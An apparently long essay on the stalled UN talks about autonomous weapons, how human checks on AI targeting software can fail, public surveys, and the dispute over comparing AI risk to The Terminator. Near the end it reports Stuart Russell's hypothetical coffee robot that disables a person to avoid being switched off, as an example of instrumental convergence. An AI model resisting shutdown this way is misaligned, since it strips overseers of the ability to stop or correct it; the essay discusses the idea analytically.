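Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, used similar words but conceded that the deal could be seen as falling short. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Another, quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), said the military powers had put up many obstacles to a protocol but that it "remains a possibility".

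Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome. One campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger". The campaigners' judgement fits the mandate's text better than Thoeni's, because a government that wants only voluntary guidelines gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it. But diplomats who have worked on the subject for 13 years may reasonably be relieved to have a deadline and an instrument to draft.

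### How campaigners banned blinding lasers and landmines

Rosert and Sauer compare three parts of the killer robots campaign's strategy with those of the campaigns for the two earlier bans. The first is how campaigners describe the issue. A good description is simple, concrete and emotional, and links the weapon to something people already condemn. The second is how they deal with other actors, for example by winning over influential organisations such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, shaming governments or giving them expert advice. The third is the institution where they seek a treaty. Campaigners can work within its rules, try to change them or go elsewhere.

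Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong beam can also destroy a tank's optical sensors and blind its crew. Diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s, under the heading "future weapons". Rosert and Sauer write that this label made the lasers seem less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage.

Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, and the ICRC took up the cause in 1989. By then the technology had advanced, and advocates discussed lasers separately from other future weapons. Their opponents could say that blinding a soldier was better than killing him. Advocates replied by describing blindness, which people could imagine even though few had seen a laser weapon. They said that the injury was permanent, that no prosthesis could restore sight, and that blinded veterans would struggle to find work and need years of care.

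The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions about blinding weapons, rather than trying to stir up the public or shame governments. Human Rights Watch later brought the issue more attention, and the United States went from opposing a ban to being one of its leading supporters. American negotiators also narrowed the ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind people permanently. The protocol that CCW members adopted in October 1995 follows the narrower version and does not cover accidental injuries.

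Landmines were already a familiar weapon, and most governments considered them legal and useful, so campaigners had to make them disreputable. The ICRC and human rights groups published data from field hospitals on how many people the mines were injuring, and photographs showed individual victims who had lost limbs. Other studies found that mines had little effect on who won a war. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines started in 1992 and soon included more than a thousand organisations. Princess Diana brought it further publicity.

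The review conference that produced the laser ban also considered landmines, but agreed only to restrict them. Canada then invited governments to negotiate outside the CCW, in what became known as the Ottawa Process. Decisions could pass with a two-thirds majority, and only states that supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. After 14 months of negotiations, governments signed a complete ban in December 1997.

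The table summarises the three cases, mostly from Rosert and Sauer's account, with the November 2026 result added.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of victims | Not central, since people could imagine blindness | Many, and central to the campaign | None that clearly show a machine's decision |
| Weapon already in use | Hardly, with a few reported uses | Yes, for over a century | Yes against objects such as radars, rarely against people |
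| Ease of definition | Fairly easy, after a dispute about intent | Fairly easy | Hard, because autonomy is a function of many weapons |
| Military value | Limited, and armies kept their other lasers | Long accepted, then disputed | High and growing |
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | CCW first, then the Ottawa Process | CCW, by consensus |
| Years to a treaty | 9 (1986 to 1995) | 5 (1992 to 1997) | None after 13 (2013 to 2026) |

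The last row depends on the starting date. The laser ban took about two decades, counting from the first discussions in the 1970s. By that measure, 13 years of talks about a more complicated weapon is not exceptionally slow.

### Why Rosert and Sauer call the strategy "suboptimal"

Rosert and Sauer criticize the campaign for copying earlier campaigns too closely when it described the issue and chose which institutions to work through. They do not object to a treaty, and Sauer belongs to ICRAC, one of the campaign's founding members. They also praise the campaign's lobbying, expert advice and coalition-building, and write that governments almost unanimously credit civil society with getting autonomous weapons onto the UN's agenda.

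Rosert and Sauer call the name "killer robots" a "double-edged sword". It attracts the media and the public, but it also suggests that the weapons don't exist yet, so governments that oppose a ban can dismiss the talks as premature. They cite the 1970s discussion of lasers as a precedent for this kind of delay.

Designers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and the crew may be able to turn it on or off, although the name "killer robots" also suggests a distinct type of machine. An autonomous drone can look just like a piloted one. Landmines and blinding lasers leave characteristic injuries, but a doctor treating a shrapnel wound can't tell whether a person or a program picked the target. Campaigners therefore find it hard to say exactly what governments should ban, or to show the public what the weapons have done.

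The legal case for banning autonomous weapons is also weaker than the case against landmines. Campaigners successfully argued that landmines kill indiscriminately, since they explode under anyone who steps on them, but engineers may eventually build autonomous weapons that make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend the ethical argument that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity. That objection would still hold if sensors improved. They also suggest asking governments to require human control of weapons instead of banning a category. Such a rule would apply whatever the weapon looked like, and nobody would have to agree on what counts as a killer robot.

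The campaign has since moved in both directions, talking of "digital dehumanisation" and demanding a treaty to prohibit and regulate the weapons. Government support has also grown. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted 30 CCW members in favour of a ban, and by November 2026 around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The new language doesn't explain all of this growth, because binding rules are easier to support than a ban and the war in Ukraine probably persuaded some governments. Russia and the United States were not among the governments won over.

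Their third recommendation is to abandon consensus inside the CCW. They write that consensus is a tradition the convention does not necessarily require, and that members could in theory decide by majority. This looks less promising after November 2026, when Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. A government that expects to lose votes has a strong reason to defend its veto. Even if a majority adopted a new protocol, it would bind only the states that accept it, so Russia could stay out.

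### The over-securitization argument

In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), Solovyeva and Hynek, security scholars at Charles University in Prague, go further than Rosert and Sauer. They say they are not arguing against a ban. They ask why such a widely supported campaign had not produced a treaty after a decade, and attribute this to "over-securitization", which means making a problem appear more urgent and important than experts would judge it to be, intentionally or not. They argue that it attracted supporters but made agreement harder.

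They describe two ways this happened, and call the first "hybridization". As a campaign gains allies, such as scientists, UN officials, companies and journalists, each describes the threat in their own words, and the message becomes inconsistent. Scientists who join also lose some of their authority as neutral experts.

Solovyeva and Hynek give examples of the inconsistency. Human Rights Watch defined the weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, while Amnesty International's definition specified human targets. The Dutch peace group PAX wrote that killer robots "do not yet exist", while the website Stop Autonomous Weapons said they were already here. The BBC reported a call to ban weapons controlled by artificial intelligence, but the ICRC said autonomous weapons need not use AI.

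The second is "grafting", a term from earlier research on the landmine ban. Campaigners attach a new cause to something people already fear or condemn, as opponents of landmines did with chemical weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that opponents of killer robots have attached their cause to too many things, including weapons of mass destruction, racial bias in software, fear of AI in general and *The Terminator*.

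They accept that campaigners often rejected the comparison with the film and that the press was largely responsible for it. Stuart Russell told CBC Radio that he had tried and failed to talk journalists out of using the picture. On this account, a popular campaign loses control of its message because so many other people repeat it.

Their best evidence that this did harm comes from Christopher Ford, who was responsible for arms control policy as a US assistant secretary of state. In 2020 he accused activists of using "evocative 'Skynet' imagery" because it works on people's emotions. He asked who would not oppose killer robots if that was what the phrase meant, and added that the world was "hardly now on an inexorable slippery slope to 'Skynet'". Ford was a senior official using the film to belittle the campaign, and the surveys of ordinary Americans could not have detected that kind of harm.

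Ford's remark doesn't show that the film changed American policy. Two years earlier, the United States had told the other CCW members that autonomous functions could help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. That argument would work equally well against a campaign with a different name.

Solovyeva and Hynek also cite China, which said in 2018 that many countries thought such weapons did not exist and that talks should first settle their technical characteristics. Russia had complained a year earlier about "the lack of working samples". Both statements fit the theory that confusion about the weapons gave governments an excuse to delay. But neither passage mentions the campaign or science fiction, and a government that wanted to delay could have asked for a better definition anyway.

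A definition Russia proposed in 2018 strengthens this suspicion. It limited fully autonomous weapons to those designed to work "without any participation of an operator". Almost every weapon has an operator who at least switches it on, so a treaty with that definition would restrict very little. Solovyeva and Hynek themselves write that the leading developers use the confusion to keep their options open.

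Some of the inconsistency comes from disagreement among specialists. Solovyeva and Hynek count only weapons that can select and attack human targets, so they exclude Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and crashes into them. Rosert and Sauer include it. They disagree about whether the target has to be a person, which has nothing to do with *The Terminator*.

If confusion about definitions had been the main obstacle, the November conference should have been much easier after the expert group agreed in September 2026 on a description of the weapons.

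The landmine campaign, which got its treaty, is an even bigger problem for the theory. More than a thousand member organisations, a princess and several governments spoke for it, so it was at least as much of a hybrid. It compared landmines to weapons of mass destruction. Rosert and Sauer write that it presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary", which is a clear case of simplifying the facts to create a stigma.

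Solovyeva and Hynek anticipate part of this objection, saying that many voices and dramatic comparisons do harm only when the weapon is hard to define and people already associate it with science fiction. This could be true, but they have only one detailed case with both features, and they know that it has not produced a treaty. They chose quotations to illustrate their argument and did not measure how inconsistent earlier campaigns had been.

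They propose a calmer debate among experts, aimed at the least that everyone can accept. The informal expert meetings of 2014 to 2016 already resembled this, and because decisions require consensus, any government can veto something more ambitious. It is hard to see what the campaign would gain by lowering its demands before the talks begin.

### The states that want the weapons

A simpler explanation for the lack of a treaty is that powerful states want autonomous weapons, and the consensus rule lets them block a ban. Ukraine and Russia are both trying to build drones that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and autonomy is an obvious solution. The United States and China each worry that the other will get ahead. All four governments could oppose a ban for these reasons even if they understood the weapons correctly.

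The landmine case supports this explanation. In the mid-1990s, when photographs of victims were already circulating and the campaign was well under way, the CCW agreed only to restrict landmines. Less than two years later, many of the same governments agreed to a complete ban through the Ottawa Process, where no state had a veto. The weapon and the pictures were the same, so they cannot explain the difference. But the Ottawa Process also had other advantages, such as Canadian leadership and anger over the weak CCW result.

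States banned blinding lasers by consensus, so a consensus rule does not make a ban impossible. But the United States came to support that ban, and the narrow wording let armies keep lasers for other uses. The campaign against blinding lasers did not have to defeat a major power determined to have the weapon. Autonomous weapons would be harder to give up, and campaigners might not accept a treaty that let armies keep the useful ones.

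Recent wars also offer a rough test of the claim that science fiction was holding up the talks. In 2017 Russia complained that there were no working examples to discuss. By 2026 activists were reporting that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few conflicts, and delegates had seen years of footage of ordinary drones killing people in Ukraine. The subject had become much less futuristic, but Russia's resistance had not softened, so its earlier complaint was probably not the real reason for its opposition. But the war may have made Russia value the weapons more at the same time, which would hide any benefit from the loss of the science fiction image.

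The veto does not explain why supporters of a treaty have stayed in the CCW. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to leave. They wrote that a new norm needs the backing of about a third of all states, including influential ones, and a "champion state" to lead the process, as Canada had done on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. Roughly 100 countries wanted binding rules in November 2026, well above the 64 or so that make up a third of the UN's 193 members. The cluster munitions process left the CCW when only 25 states had signed a declaration in favour of it.

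The supporters still lack a champion. The seven countries behind the November proposal could try to lead a separate process, and some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider one. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the countries most likely to build the weapons. The Ottawa Treaty has influenced even some governments that never joined it, but giving up autonomy in weapons would be a bigger sacrifice than giving up landmines was.

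### What three cases can show about imagery

The three cases differ in whether there were photographs of victims, how easy the weapon was to define, its military value and the forum's rules. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also unusually good in the mid-1990s, while the talks of November 2026 took place during wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. With only three cases, any one of these differences could explain why two campaigns succeeded and the third has not. Imagery is one possible explanation, but the comparison gives no reason to favor it over the others.

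Rosert and Sauer acknowledge part of this problem, saying that their method cannot show how much each component matters. Another difficulty is that both of the earlier campaigns they chose succeeded. If an unsuccessful campaign also had photographs and a clear message, those advantages would look less important.

Napalm is a close comparison. Armies had already used it, its effects were easy to describe, and people had seen real pictures of burned Vietnamese children. Those pictures were not enough to get a ban from a forum that works by consensus. In 1980, governments agreed only to restrict the use of incendiary weapons.

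Lasers also had a science fiction image. *Star Wars* showed laser weapons to a wide audience in 1977, yet diplomats banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Advocates of that ban talked about blindness rather than ray guns, which supports Rosert and Sauer's advice to describe what a weapon does to people. The ban also suggests that a campaign can succeed despite an association with science fiction if it describes the harm concretely.

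The comparison is more useful for distinguishing between putting a weapon on the agenda and securing a treaty. Killer robots became a regular subject at the UN within a year of the campaign's launch and received enormous press coverage, but no treaty has followed. The treaty on blinding lasers came about with much less publicity, mainly through expert meetings and quiet persuasion. A name that attracts journalists might therefore help at the agenda stage but do little in later negotiations, where delegates already know the subject and argue over single words.

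Human Rights Watch's backing also helped put killer robots on the agenda, but attention has not always led to commitment. Germany's governing parties have called for a ban in their coalition agreements since 2013, and French President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that he was "dead against" autonomous weapons. But in November 2026 neither country insisted on a fully binding treaty.

If the imagery affected the negotiations, it probably had little influence on Russia, which has other strong reasons to object. It could have mattered more to governments such as Norway and Canada, which led earlier bans but had stayed relatively quiet on autonomous weapons when Rosert and Sauer wrote. Their officials may have thought the subject sounded silly, or they may have been concerned about their allies and their own plans to buy drones. Interviews with these officials would be better evidence of their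 reasons than another comparison of treaties.

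## Targeting software and other dangers the pictures leave out

The Geneva talks concern weapons that attack on their own, as do most of the pictures published with news of the talks. But armies also use AI in offices, where software proposes targets and a person approves or rejects them. Some critics argue that killer robot imagery diverts attention from this use of AI. People who have learned to fear robot soldiers may be reassured to hear that a human makes the final decision, even if that human has only a few seconds to make it.

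In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), the media scholar Jutta Weber argues that Hollywood exaggerates the power of AI so much that it draws attention away from the real danger. People debate whether machines can become conscious and mostly overlook the loss of meaningful human control over systems that armies are already building. She prefers *Slaughterbots*, in which people use social media profiles to pick the drones' victims. This method is closer to real targeting software than anything in *The Terminator*. But nobody in *Slaughterbots* reviews a list of names, so the film doesn't show viewers how a human check can fail.

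Anyone can verify that the pictures leave out targeting software. Most writing on the subject assumes that this omission makes the public or governments less concerned about the software, but that effect is much harder to show.

### Robots, blue code and borrowed photographs

The political scientist Anna Nadibaidze describes these pictures in the most detail, in *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024). She found metallic humanoids that carry guns, press nuclear buttons or march in ranks. Other common pictures show running code on a blue background, or soldiers in virtual reality headsets. She gives examples but did not sample or count the pictures, so her essay cannot show how common each type is.

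Robot imagery also appears outside the press. In April 2024, Nadibaidze photographed a cut-out metal robot at the entrance to a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons, which diplomats, academics and campaigners attended.

More realistic pictures can mislead too. Many articles about autonomous weapons show the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone with a human pilot. Editors like these photographs because the US Department of Defense releases them free of copyright. They usually show equipment in training or tests, not in a war. An editor who replaces the Terminator with one of them is using a picture supplied by a military with an interest in the debate.

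*Transcending the fog of war?* (Huelss, 2024) describes how the American military promotes AI as a form of improved vision that gives commanders better "situational awareness". A photograph of an officer studying a bright, detailed screen fits this account well, but it does not show whether the information on the screen is correct.

Newspapers have practical reasons for using pictures of robots. Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute explained in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that most journalists rely on stock photo libraries, which offer little besides robots. These pictures can match the text poorly. Travers's preview promised to discuss "algorithmic warfare" but appeared with a picture of a robot army. After technology executives published their open letter in August 2017, Teffer joked in *'Killer robots' are not about Terminator* that photo editors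 "must have had a field day".

The pictures can change, though. Three coders recorded what appeared in 818 pictures that six German newspapers and magazines printed with articles about AI in general. Robots made up 16% of the objects they identified in pictures from 2019, but only 7% in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People made up about 45% in both periods. However, robots were the most common type of picture, and a growing one, in a collection of online AI news from 2015 to 2019. *Robots and Code*, which examines selected German articles from 2024 on the dangers of AI, notes that journalists still illustrate those dangers with robots and androids.

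One plausible reason for the German decline is that millions of people had by then used a chatbot, so editors could print a picture of one and expect readers to recognise it. Targeting software has no familiar image like this, and armies are unlikely to publish pictures of it.

Nadibaidze suggests showing the people behind these systems and the soldiers and civilians the systems may affect, for example with photographs of destroyed homes. This would be an improvement, but a photograph of a ruined house cannot show whether a program or an analyst chose it as a target. The answer would have to go in a caption, and often nobody outside the army knows it.

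### How a human check can fail

The ICRC uses the term "decision support" for any computerised tool that informs human decisions, including tools that suggest houses to bomb or safe evacuation routes.

Armies have good reasons to want such tools. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that commanders must combine a lot of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions. Software could save many lives by noticing a school that a tired analyst missed.

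Targeting software could also produce more targets than people can check. Suppose an officer reviews 40 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, spending 12 minutes on each. Four are mistakes, and the officer catches three, so one wrong target gets through. The army then installs software that proposes 400 targets per shift with the same 10% error rate. The officer now has 72 seconds for each and catches only a quarter of the 40 mistakes, so 30 wrong targets get through. Wrong approvals have risen thirtyfold while targets have risen tenfold, even though the software is as accurate as the old method and a human still approves every strike.

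The officer could in principle slow down, but a target may move, aircraft may be waiting, and commanders who have paid for a faster system expect faster results. The officer may also have to explain rejecting a target, but can approve one with a single click.

People who work with machines are also prone to *automation bias*, a tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people did a simulated flight task, some with help from a computer that was usually but not always right. Those with the computer did worse at monitoring than those without it, missing events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

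Automation bias varies with people's experience and knowledge of AI. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found in 2024 that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, that people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and that the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Training may therefore help. But it is hard to learn from mistakes that nobody reports, and an officer who approves a wrong target may never find out, especially if the army records everyone it kills as an enemy.

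If the strike kills the wrong people, responsibility is unclear. The officer approved it, but had little time and could not see why the program had proposed it. The programmers can say that they built an advisory tool and a human made the decision. A senior commander may have decided how much evidence the program needed to list someone, but never seen a name. With an autonomous weapon, it is at least obvious that nobody approved the particular target. Here the records show that a human did, so it is easier to miss how weak the check was.

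Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, treat these problems in how people and machines interact as central to the debate. They add that military decision support is a long-standing trend in many countries.

### Israel's targeting software in Gaza

In November 2023 the Israeli military said on its website that a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", was helping it produce targets quickly. The military said that the system recommended targets to a human analyst, and that its recommendations were meant to match the analyst's own identification.

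Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a less careful process to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said another program, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred, found the program right about 90% of the time, and then let officers rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, and according to these accounts, the main purpose of that check was to make sure the target was a man.

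The military denied this. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

Israel's own statements establish that it used AI to recommend targets quickly and that Lavender existed. The claim that human checks became a formality depends on six anonymous officers, whose first-hand accounts are substantial evidence, but outsiders can't check their figures. If those figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one officer spending 20 seconds per name could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. The public evidence does not show how many of the 37,000 people on the list the army attacked, or how many strikes a slower check would have prevented.

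The officers also said that commanders had allowed strikes on one junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. If that is true, many of the deaths resulted from a policy that humans chose and would have occurred even if Lavender had made no mistakes. Focusing on the software could then be a distraction too.

Less is known about the American strikes on Iran in 2026. Jungherr and colleagues write that the strikes "reportedly" relied on AI to select targets and that, according to reports, AI let the United States hit an unprecedented number of them in a short time. A *Washington Post* headline in March called Anthropic's Claude "central" to the campaign. Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons did not cover software that advises a human.

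### What people in nine countries accept

The survey by Jungherr and his colleagues is the best evidence on how the public compares autonomous weapons with other military AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

The researchers chose uses that differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. In the three non-lethal uses, AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends safe evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the three lethal uses, AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes, suggests attack options during combat, or runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The table gives the average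 rating for each use.

| | Supply routes | Evacuation routes | Disrupting communications | Air strike targets | Attack options | Autonomous defence system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
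| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Average of the nine | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 |

The autonomous defence system scored lowest in every country, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People were almost as comfortable with software that identifies targets for air strikes, the use closest to the Gospel, as with software that disrupts enemy communications, which kills nobody directly.

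Support is probably somewhat lower than these averages suggest. Many people did not rate any of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". In France 28.5% chose it for all six, compared with 6.6% in China. People who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no ratings. The last question also described a defence system, and the researchers expect stronger objections to an offensive weapon.

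The survey measured that objection separately, by asking whether people agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement with that statement was high, ranging from 5.49 out of 7 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet German respondents rated the autonomous defence system 4.15, which is slightly favourable. Some people evidently accept the principle but make an exception for a weapon that defends their own side.

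Jungherr and his colleagues then tested which attitudes predicted support for military AI across all six uses, controlling for age, sex, education and the other attitudes. Belief in the benefits of AI was the strongest predictor, with each extra point on that scale associated with 0.45 points more support. Each extra point on the scale of hawkish views about military force was associated with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support ($-0.01$, with a margin of error that included zero).

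When the researchers analysed only the autonomous defence system, the weapon the principle describes, stronger opposition on principle did go with clearly lower support. The link was about half as strong for the three lethal uses together, and slightly positive for the non-lethal uses.

The unexpected link between seeing AI as risky and supporting its military uses was modest, at 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. It may reflect a wish to keep up with rival countries, but the researchers also suggest that some respondents see AI as powerful, and therefore as both dangerous and useful. Some people may also give high numbers to most questions, which would create a positive link where none exists and hide part of any negative link between principled opposition and support. The survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

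### Did the campaign narrow people's concern?

After more than a decade of campaigning against killer robots, people who strongly object to machines that kill on their own are hardly more worried than anyone else about machines that help humans kill. Supporters of the diversion claim could read this as a warning that the campaign may have taught the public to worry about machines that kill on their own and to treat human approval as the solution in all other cases.

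But people may have good reasons for judging that case worse. If a human reviews a target, that person may notice a mistake and can be questioned afterwards. The principle in the survey also concerns decisions that machines make without human control, so a person can hold it firmly and still accept software that only advises. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military AI, warns that criticisms of one type of system do not always apply to another and urges people to specify which system they mean. On that view, it is sensible to judge the six uses differently.

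The averages fit this second reading slightly better. Support fell a little when AI suggested attacks during combat and further when no human was involved, rather than dropping only for the one use that resembles a killer robot. This suggests that respondents were thinking about how much the machine did.

However, the question about air strikes did not mention how long anyone would spend checking the targets, and most respondents probably imagined a careful officer. We can't infer from their answers whether they would accept 20 seconds per name, which is the kind of situation the diversion claim is mainly about. People could be right to rank autonomous weapons last and still overestimate how much protection human approval gives.

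The survey cannot show which of the two readings is right, because it has no comparison group that never encountered killer robot imagery. Its questions do not mention killer robots, but respondents in all nine countries have grown up with such images. Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which they show a picture of a robot soldier to half of a sample and no picture to the rest, then ask everyone how much it worries them that an officer approves hundreds of targets a day. If the people who saw the robot were less worried, that would be evidence of diversion. In the earlier experiments on the label, researchers asked only about autonomous weapons, so they could not have detected this effect.

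### When campaigners and diplomats took up targeting software

Campaigners noticed the problem early. In 2018, for example, ICRAC members supported the protest at Google against Project Maven. In November 2019 Article 36's *Targeting people*, a briefing for the CCW talks, raised the subject of algorithmic bias, though its focus was still autonomous weapons. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and stressed that this would not address all the concerns.

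The reports from Gaza made targeting software more central to the campaign's work. In April 2024 Stop Killer Robots issued a statement expressing alarm at the reported use of Lavender, while acknowledging that it was not an autonomous weapon. The campaign also warned that year of technology that reduces people "to data points", according to *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025). This familiar complaint about digital dehumanisation applies to software that lists people as targets as well as to drones.

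For some researchers, an interest in killer robots also led to an interest in targeting software. In *Q&A*, an interview for the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, Nadibaidze told Marijan that her doctoral research had covered the global debate on autonomous weapons. The project that employed her then produced the 2024 review of decision-support systems. These specialists are not typical of the public, but their example suggests that attention to one need not reduce attention to the other.

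The CCW talks have been slower to adapt and, SIPRI notes, have historically focused on autonomous weapons. Some participants have argued that decision-support systems also fall within the expert group's mandate, which covers "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, and have cited Israel's reported use of such systems. A separate series of international meetings on responsible military AI, begun in 2023, is broader in scope but cannot make law. In its 2025 comparison of the two technologies, SIPRI wrote that decision support raises issues the autonomous weapons talks had neglected or barely explored, and called for more research on them.

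The imagery may have contributed to this narrow focus, but governments had other reasons for it. They gave the expert group a mandate on autonomous weapons and have struggled to agree even on those. Several military powers also already use targeting software, and they would probably resist limits on it more strongly than limits on weapons they have not yet deployed.

The definition the expert group agreed in September 2026 separates autonomous weapons from targeting software by requiring that no human operator intervenes. An army could therefore argue that a system falls outside it because an officer has to press "approve" before each strike, however little time the officer has to think.

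## The dispute over comparing AI risk to The Terminator

People who warn of catastrophic AI risk also struggle to illustrate the danger, because it too is mostly software. The killer robots campaign chose its own name, though it kept its distance from Skynet, while AI researchers chose neither that name nor the association with *The Terminator*. When asked whether they mean something like the film, many of them say no. Since 2022, a few writers who share their fears have argued that the truthful answer is yes.

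Both sides argue from the films and from their own experience of explaining AI risk. None of the participants measured how listeners react to the comparison.

### Hatred, consciousness and robots

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* contains a typical disavowal of the *Terminator* comparison. The Institute complains about newspaper articles that show an armed, evil-looking robot and warn of machines rising up. It says these articles contain misconceptions about consciousness, evil and robots. It argues that consciousness is irrelevant because a driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. It calls evil a "red herring" because people who build a dam over an anthill don't hate the ants. It also says a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection".

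Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that all sides were "annoyed with the journalists who insist on putting a picture of the Terminator" on their articles. He said nobody sensible expected computers to start wanting to hurt people for no reason. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that films about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk. The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) quoted both remarks and disagreed with them in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*.

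In a 2019 Facebook thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell explained why a machine need not hate people to act against them. His example is a robot that gets a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. With probability $p$, a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is $1-p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. However small $p$ is, the robot does best by pressing the button. This is a simple case of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and gain power.

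Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. The neuroscientist Tony Zador added that attacking people is risky, because they fight back. Both objections fit into the same sum. Let $c$ be a penalty that the designers attach to pressing the button, and $q$ the probability that people retaliate and stop the robot. The robot can now expect $1-q-c$ if it presses, so it does so only if

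$$p > q + c.$$

If the chance of a switch-off is 1%, a penalty worth a twentieth of a cup of coffee is enough to protect the person. LeCun is therefore right that a safeguard works when the designers think of it. But if they don't foresee a way of doing harm, the penalty $c$ for that harm is zero, and the threat of retaliation might do little to deter a very capable machine either.

LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because a company full of clever people had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Facebook corrected its mistake, but the two men never settled whether the makers of a far more capable system could do the same.

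### "Don't fear the Terminator"

The thread began with LeCun and Zador's Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, which primates evolved because dominance helped them reproduce. Machines have no such history, they said, and will have whatever goals we give them. LeCun and Zador also called the "Terminator scenario" a distraction from real risks such as unemployment and the use of AI in war. In the thread, Zador likewise called "killer robots that dominate or step on humans" a distraction.

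This is a good reply to someone who fears that computers will develop a lust for power, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose coffee robot has none. LeCun and Zador did respond to the coffee argument when Russell raised it in the thread, but in the article they refuted only the weaker version of the worry, which the film had made easy to find.

Some press coverage kept the same frame. The Next Web (2019) introduced the exchange with the question "will AI rise up and murder us all?" before explaining that the debate was about instrumental convergence. Yoshua Bengio, who thought Russell's concern deserved more research, said in the thread that this was quite different from the "terminator scenarios" in the media.

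Warnings about AI can still be dismissed when they leave out the film. In *Domination*, Butterick explains the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of an AI that is assigned to make paperclips and consumes everything on the planet to make more of them. The example involves no soldiers or hatred, but Butterick reports that "eyes start rolling" at about this point. He also reports that a friend called him a "religious zealot" during a conversation about chatbots.

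### The case for saying yes

In the *Weeds* episode, the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was "for real". The blogger skluug thinks she should have said yes, apart from the time travel. skluug reduces the case for worrying about AI to two claims: people may one day build an AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. These claims are also the film's premise. Someone who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes machines exterminating humanity will leave listeners wondering whether they have misunderstood.

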